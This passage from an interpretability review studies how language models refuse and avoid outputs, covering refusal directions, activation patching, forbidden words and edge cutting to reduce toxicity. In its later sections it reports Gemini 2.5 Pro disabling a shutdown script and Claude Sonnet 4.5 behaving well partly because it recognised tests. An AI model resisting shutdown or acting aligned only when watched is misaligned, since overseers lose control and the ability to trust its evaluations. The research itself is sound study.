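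This experiment shows where training can add refusals without too many side effects, which may not be where the original model produces them. Strengthening a behaviour in one place can be useful even if the model normally creates it somewhere else.

### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues argue that, in the athlete example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when asked about a person, and that recognising the name inhibits the features for declining. This is the reverse of the refusals discussed so far, which occur only when a request triggers them.

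In this case, suppression helps produce the answer, not the refusal. We classify a behaviour as avoidance because of what the model does not write, so the classification doesn't show whether the model uses suppression to produce it.

Something similar may happen with harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues removed the harmful-generation weights, the models became more likely to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on ordinary requests for financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually apologised and then answered anyway. The researchers infer that some of the removed weights normally inhibit refusal.

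The two findings may still involve different mechanisms, since one concerns declining to answer for lack of knowledge and the other concerns refusing on safety grounds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that refusals about safety and about lack of ability have noticeably different directions. The evidence that recognised names switch off a default of declining to answer also comes from only one model.

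### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

If refusal worked like a switch, turning it off and turning it on should take equally local changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, using questions with two possible answers, A and B. Each prompt had two versions, one with an instruction to answer and one with an instruction to withhold the answer and refuse. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B.

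Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the correct answer perfectly from the model's activations, even when the model refused to give it. They then copied the residual stream between a run where the model answered and a run where it refused. Copying only the final token position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the correct answer every time, although half of the outputs also contained refusal wording. Copying that position in the other direction never produced a refusal, but copying the last three positions produced one 84% of the time.

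One of their measures is hard to interpret. After they copied a single position from the refusing run, the model still gave the correct answer 50% of the time. They take this as a sign that the patch failed to restore suppression, but guessing between A and B would also give 50%, so the patch may have removed the answer without producing a refusal. The clearest difference is therefore that releasing the answer took one position, while producing an actual refusal took several.

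A control experiment tested whether any instruction that overrides the right answer would behave like this. When Qwen was told to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, copying one position worked in both directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying one position in the reverse direction produced the wrong letter every time in the wrong-letter test, but produced a refusal only 17% of the time in the refusal test. This suggests that the difficulty is specific to refusing. However, the wrong letter already appears in the prompt as an option, while the answering prompt contains no request to refuse, and this may be part of the reason a refusal is harder to import.

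The ease of restoring an answer is less specific to refusal. The same single-position patch also restored the correct answer when the instruction was to write "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP". Answers may generally be easy to restore when the prompt still contains the question and both options.

These results can be reconciled with the comparison by Orgad and colleagues, which made refusal look compact, because breaking refusal is a different test from creating it. If disturbing a short range of layers breaks refusal, then refusal depends on those layers, but they may not be enough to create it. A refusal can need contributions at several positions. Disturbing any one of them might then release the answer, while restoring the refusal would require all of them. The 2024 finding that one direction can induce refusal is also consistent with this, because Arditi and colleagues added the direction at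 every token position.

The experiments with directions are harder to reconcile. For each pair of runs, Liu and colleagues calculated the change in the residual stream from answering to refusing. Between 84% and 89% of this change, depending on the layer, lay along one direction shared by all the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding half of the average change at one layer stopped the model from answering, but refusals became common only at twice the average change. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the change was similarly concentrated, yet adding or removing the direction had little effect on behaviour.

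The type of refusal may explain why these results differ from those of 2024. Here the model withheld a harmless answer because the prompt told it to, whereas Arditi and colleagues studied refusals that training had produced. Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on a small, filtered set of realistic harmful requests, but they describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how common the asymmetry is. Either way, a direction can account for most of the difference between answering and refusing without giving a researcher reliable control over whether the model answers or refuses.

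### Compact as a direction, spread across heads

A model can have a compact refusal direction even if no single head is responsible for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total amount written along the refusal direction exceeds 5. Ten strong heads, two in each of five consecutive layers, write 0.6 each. Twenty other heads elsewhere write 0.2 each. The total is 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 10, so the model refuses.

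| Contribution removed | Total left | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes |
| One strong head | 9.4 | Yes |
| Both strong heads in one layer | 8.8 | Yes |
| All ten strong heads | 4 | No |
| Everything along the direction | 0 | No |

At the level of directions, refusal has one cause, because the direction adds up what every head writes. The strong heads are also all within a band of five layers. But a researcher who removed heads one at a time, or even one layer at a time, would see the model refuse every time and might conclude that none of them mattered. Phi-4-mini behaved similarly when Frank changed one head, then groups of heads within a layer, then ten heads across layers. Liu and colleagues also found that patching single heads at their main test site in Qwen2.5-7B did not change behaviour in either direction, and neither did patching only the attention or only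 the MLP.

The example also shows why it helps to measure the total as well as whether the model refuses. Removing one strong head lowers the total by 6%, which is easy to detect on a continuous scale but doesn't change the output. Detecting a gate, a head that acts through other heads, would need a further test. Suppose a gate wrote only 0.1 itself but made each of the 10 strong heads write 0.06 more. Its full effect would be 0.1 + 10 × 0.06 = 0.7, larger than that of any strong head, but direct logit attribution would rank it below all 30 heads.

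The same could be true of a behaviour that produces an output. The contributions of ten heads could add up to "Paris", and the direction for "Paris" would look just as compact. A comparison between refusal and a produced output is therefore fair only if it describes both at the same level. Orgad and colleagues made such a comparison for ranges of layers and found refusal more compact, but none of these studies made one for heads.

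## Which avoidance behaviours are worth choosing for circuit analysis?

Some of the difficulties described so far depend on which avoidance behaviour researchers study, so they can rule out many poor candidates before running an experiment.

### Six criteria

A behaviour is a good candidate if it meets these conditions:

1. The researcher can name the suppressed output. Otherwise there is no token for direct logit attribution.
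2. Matched contrast pairs exist. Patching finds the parts that respond to the difference between two prompts, so a loose match mixes the avoidance with whatever else changed.
3. The score has room to fall as well as rise. If the unwanted word already has a probability near zero, suppressing it further hardly changes the score.
4. A version of the model without the behaviour is available, such as the model before training or the same model without an instruction. This shows that the model would otherwise give the output, and isn't simply incapable of it.
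5. Removing the proposed cause brings back the specific output. Damage can make almost any answer disappear, but it is unlikely to make a particular word appear.
6. The result holds in generated text and on ordinary prompts. A component can change one token's score on a carefully built sentence without changing what the model writes.

The second condition is easy to get wrong even on a simple task. *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a post accompanying Wang and colleagues' paper on the names task, describes an early mistake. The researchers ablated heads by replacing each head's activations with averages over other names-task sentences. Those sentences all repeat a name, so the averages still encoded that some name had occurred twice, and ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little. Someone studying a ban on "damn" would make the same mistake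 by averaging over prompts that all contain the ban.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend closely matched prompts when searching for components and a much wider range when confirming the result. They also warn that the logit difference can improve even when an intervention damages the model, which is why the fifth condition requires the output itself. In the earlier example, the suppressing component left "damn" with a logit of 1 and "darn" with 4. Removing it raises "damn" to 6, so the logit of "damn" minus that of "darn" goes from −3 to 2. If an intervention instead halves every logit, the difference goes from −3 to −1.5, which counts as 30% of a full recovery even though the logit of "damn" has fallen.

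The names task shows why the sixth condition matters. GPT-2 Small almost always chose the right name in the original study of indirect object identification (IOI), but that result was an average. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) tested every combination of names, places and objects that fitted a set of the original templates, about 9 million sentences. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa".

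Wang and colleagues also used their explanation of the circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit picks out the name that occurs only once, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too. For example, if a story introduces David and Elizabeth, says that David had a good day, and then has Elizabeth give someone a bone, GPT-2 Small may write that she gives it to Elizabeth. Adding such sentences raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. The explanation therefore held on new prompts where the behaviour failed more often.

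### Five behaviours compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections. They apply when the researcher uses a suitable score, such as the logit difference when there are two tokens to compare.

| Behaviour | Output can be named | Matched pairs | Score can move both ways | Version without it | Specific output returns | Holds in generated and ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
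| Indirect object task (not repeating "John") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Copy suppression | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Forbidden word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Refusal | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Toxicity avoidance | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Copy suppression lacks a clean contrast pair because the repeated word both prompts the prediction and triggers its suppression. Replacing the first "love" in "All's fair in love and" removes both the word that head 10.7 attends to and the reason earlier layers predicted "love" again. For both copy suppression and the names task, the closest thing to a model without the behaviour is a checkpoint from early in training, when the Pythia models copied names but did not yet suppress them.

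Avoiding a forbidden word is a better choice, because deleting the ban from the prompt gives the same model without the behaviour. Its ratings are weaker in places because the experiments so far used very short answers. The clearest case of a suppressed word returning, "California" in Llama-2, also came from a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it.

Refusal gets a mixed rating for matched pairs because harmful and harmless requests differ in more than whether the model refuses them. Comparing the model before and after chat training is also a poor match, since that training changes much more than refusal. But interventions on refusal have changed whole replies in many models, including by making them give relevant answers to requests they had refused.

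A high rating does not mean that researchers will find a compact circuit. The forbidden word ties with the indirect object task for the best ratings in the table, yet nobody has fully explained the heads that suppress it. Copy suppression rates slightly lower, but McDougall and colleagues explained most of what head 10.7 does. They started with a head, whereas these criteria are for researchers who start with a behaviour. The criteria help them recognise a correct explanation, but the behaviour may still depend on many components.

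### Why toxicity avoidance does worst

One advantage of studying toxicity avoidance is that researchers can compare the same model before and after training. The main problem is that there is no agreed boundary between toxic and harmless text. "Delusional" is an ordinary word in a psychiatry textbook and an insult in a reply to a stranger. A researcher who counts only swear words as toxic could reasonably identify different components from one who also counts contempt. This is a practical concern because most value vectors in GPT-2 Medium point towards one kind of toxicity and away from another.

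Researchers often use a classifier to decide whether a model has avoided a behaviour such as toxicity. The classifier gives one score to a whole passage, and that score does not split into contributions from each model component as a logit does. Classifiers also miss some kinds of toxicity. If a classifier gives swearing a high score and polite cruelty a low one, a component that replaces swear words with polite cruelty will appear to make the model less toxic.

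A model can also comply in many ways, such as choosing a milder word, changing the subject, ending the sentence early or writing something dull. These may rely on different components, and an average over thousands of prompts mixes them together. Incoherent text can also get a good score because it is rarely insulting.

### Cutting twelve connections

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to make GPT-2 Small less toxic by removing a few connections between its components. This method differs from the circuit breaking that failed to remove knowledge about biological threats. They treated the model as a graph, much as ACDC does, with 158 nodes (its input, output, attention heads and MLPs) and 11,611 edges.

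To choose which edges to cut, they gave every edge a weight w between 0 and 1:

value passed on = w × normal value + (1 − w) × replacement value

The replacement was either zero or the node's average output. All weights started at 1, and the researchers adjusted them to keep the loss low on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text while raising it on toxic posts from 4chan. They increased a penalty on cutting edges during the search, to favour finding an effective set of cuts first and then making it smaller. At the end they rounded each weight, so that every edge was either intact or cut.

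The toxic posts were selected with Google's Perspective classifier, and another classifier, Detoxify, scored the model's own writing from 0 to 1. The table compares the two edited models with two forms of further training. "Gradient ascent" raises the loss on toxic text, while "joint fine-tuning" is also meant to preserve performance on ordinary text.

| Model | Toxicity of its writing | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
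|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges set to their averages | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Cutting 12 edges, about 0.1% of the total, reduced toxicity by 28% and did almost no harm to the model's predictions. Cutting 84 edges reduced it by 38%. Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all the toxicity but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage. Such a model could fail to answer an insult calmly, so cutting edges has an advantage over joint fine-tuning in this respect.

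A toxicity score can be misleading because a model that training has wrecked can still get a nearly perfect one. After gradient ascent, the model's toxicity score was 0.015, but its loss on ordinary text was 15.287. It would have had a lower loss, about 10.8, if it had given every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability.

The researchers also report a larger drop, from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 cuts, on prompts chosen because the original model's responses had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Part of this drop could be chance, because if those responses were randomly sampled, a second sample from the unedited model might have scored lower too. The average over all prompts is a safer measure.

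The loss on toxic text is harder to explain. The stated aim was to raise it, but it rose by only 0.07 with 12 cuts and fell slightly with 84. The edited models wrote less toxic text but predicted other people's toxic text about as well as before. The cuts therefore did not remove the ability to predict insults, and may only have made the model less likely to continue in a toxic style. The two measures also define toxicity differently, so a component that matters for one may not matter for the other.

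Li and colleagues describe their result as a cut through a circuit. A complete circuit runs from input to output and is enough to produce the behaviour, while a cut only has to interrupt the behaviour somewhere. They found a small set of 12 edges that toxic writing in GPT-2 Small partly depends on, but did not work out what information those edges carry. They also did not compare the set with random sets of the same size, although cutting these edges had little effect on ordinary text, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

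The study did not show how a model avoids toxicity, because the original model was not avoiding it. In the edited model, the cause of the avoidance is known exactly, because the edit removed 12 specific connections. A small set of changes can therefore make a model somewhat less toxic, even though DPO works through small shifts in many neurons. This supports the earlier suggestion that the spread of these shifts comes partly from the training method and not from toxicity avoidance itself.

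A second experiment shows that the result is much easier to judge when the behaviour has a clear boundary. Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, then used the same method to stop it recognising one of them, such as 3. They merged the labels into five pairs so that the method could not simply disconnect the output for 3. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges reduced accuracy on new images of that digit from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. The near-chance accuracy showed that the network could no longer classify a 3, but researchers have no comparable baseline for judging when a language model has stopped being toxic.

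### Asking a narrower question

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by replacing "How does the model avoid toxicity?" with "What lowers this insult's logit after training on this prompt?" The study could then go as follows:

1. Find prompts on which the original model's most likely next word is one particular insult, and the trained model's is one particular mild word.
2. Run both models on the same prompt and measure the logit of the insult minus the logit of the mild word.
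3. Copy activations from the original model into the trained one, and look for a small set of components that brings the insult back.
4. Check whether the same components matter for other insults and other prompts.
5. Let the model write freely with those components changed, and measure how much of the training's overall effect disappears.

The first three steps meet most of the criteria. The insult is specified, the prompts are identical, the score can rise or fall, and the original model provides the comparison. Copying between models is reasonable here because preference training changes the weights very little.

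Narrowing the behaviour this way also leaves a lot out. The prompt makes an insult the obvious next word, but a trained model may avoid insults mainly by being less likely to write a phrase like "My boss is a complete" in the first place. Tracing the next word after that phrase would miss this, along with sarcasm, threats and contempt that contain no insulting word. The last step matters because components that fully explain one insult might explain very little of the overall drop in toxicity.

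Researchers working on Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowed a question about avoidance in a similar way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic tested the model for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The question "Why does the model no longer misbehave?" is as vague as the question about toxicity, because the model could have misbehaved in countless ways.

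The Anthropic researchers asked instead whether Sonnet behaved well because it recognised the tests. They took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then returned at a rate of about 8%. Although the researchers could not have named the missing outputs in advance, they could build a contrast pair around a likely reason for the avoidance. As with the refusal direction, the result does not show which components produce the representation, and the researchers write in their post that the intervention only partly solved the problem.

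### Easy tasks and important ones

Wang and colleagues say they chose the names task because they expected to succeed. They argue that an algorithmic task requires separate steps, which separate components are more likely to carry out. A single circuit is also more likely to handle every example. Before Redwood Research published the study, it asked the public for more behaviours to investigate. Its request, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2 Small*, gives the names task as an example, along with completing an acronym, such as writing "BGA" after "Big Government Agency (". In both cases the researcher knows exactly what the model should write.

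Clean tasks are also useful for testing methods, as the names task was for the circuit searches described earlier. Toxicity avoidance cannot be used this way because there is no established answer to compare results with.

Wang and colleagues call their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the idea of searching only where the light is good. They think the names task is probably unrepresentative, and suspect that most behaviours of language models consist of many overlapping rules of thumb spread across the model. If they are right, success on clean tasks is weak evidence of how hard other behaviours will be to analyse.

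*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by many of the field's researchers, makes the same criticism. It discusses streetlight interpretability alongside the trouble that circuit methods have with negative behaviour and the limits of human-defined tasks. Conmy, Goldowsky-Dill, Heimersheim and Nanda, who developed or refined several of the methods described above, co-wrote the survey.

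Nanda, a co-author of *Copy Suppression*, has since moved further away from clean tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his DeepMind team's new approach, Nanda (2025) says the team starts with everything that might help artificial general intelligence go well, then keeps only problems that seem essential to that goal, suit interpretability researchers and can be tested on today's models. He uses the Sonnet case as an example. He says that subtracting a simple difference in activations worked there, while the field's long effort to almost completely reverse-engineer models was basically no use.

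By default, the team's post does not recommend working on toy models or small models such as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. It also does not recommend models specially trained to show a behaviour. Projects on any of these models can still be worthwhile, but the team wants a stronger argument for them. By this standard, the names task and head 10.7 are poor choices for a new project, and refusal in a current chat model is a better one.

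Even so, the team's approach does not necessarily encourage circuit analysis of refusal. The post recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for a larger goal. One of its examples is extracting harmful knowledge from a model that refuses well. A clever prompt might extract that knowledge without revealing anything about how the model refuses.

The post also advises trying the simplest method first. In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team did not need to look for a circuit to find what triggered the behaviour, but their answer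 does not explain how the model carried it out.

Critics worry that demanding early practical results will steer researchers away from basic discoveries. One commenter on the post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* rejects judging interpretability by safety-related proxy tasks. The DeepMind team partly agrees. It says that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many, and that more ambitious reverse engineering might still succeed with enough time. It argues only that the field currently does too much of this work.

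The way researchers choose tasks could also make avoidance look harder to localise, even if there were no difference between equally simple examples of avoidance and output-producing behaviours. Researchers chose many of the best-known output-producing behaviours because these looked easy, but chose toxicity and refusal because they matter. A fair sample of output-producing behaviours would have to include vague ones such as "gives helpful advice", which, like toxicity avoidance, has no agreed boundary and would do about as badly on these criteria.

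For a new study, the best compromise is probably to forbid a current open chat model from saying a particular word. This task meets most of the criteria, and people want these models to follow such instructions. Researchers could then test whether the components that suppress the word also affect refusals. If so, they could use the easier task to study refusal, which matters more. Otherwise, they will have to study refusal directly, where comparisons are less clean.
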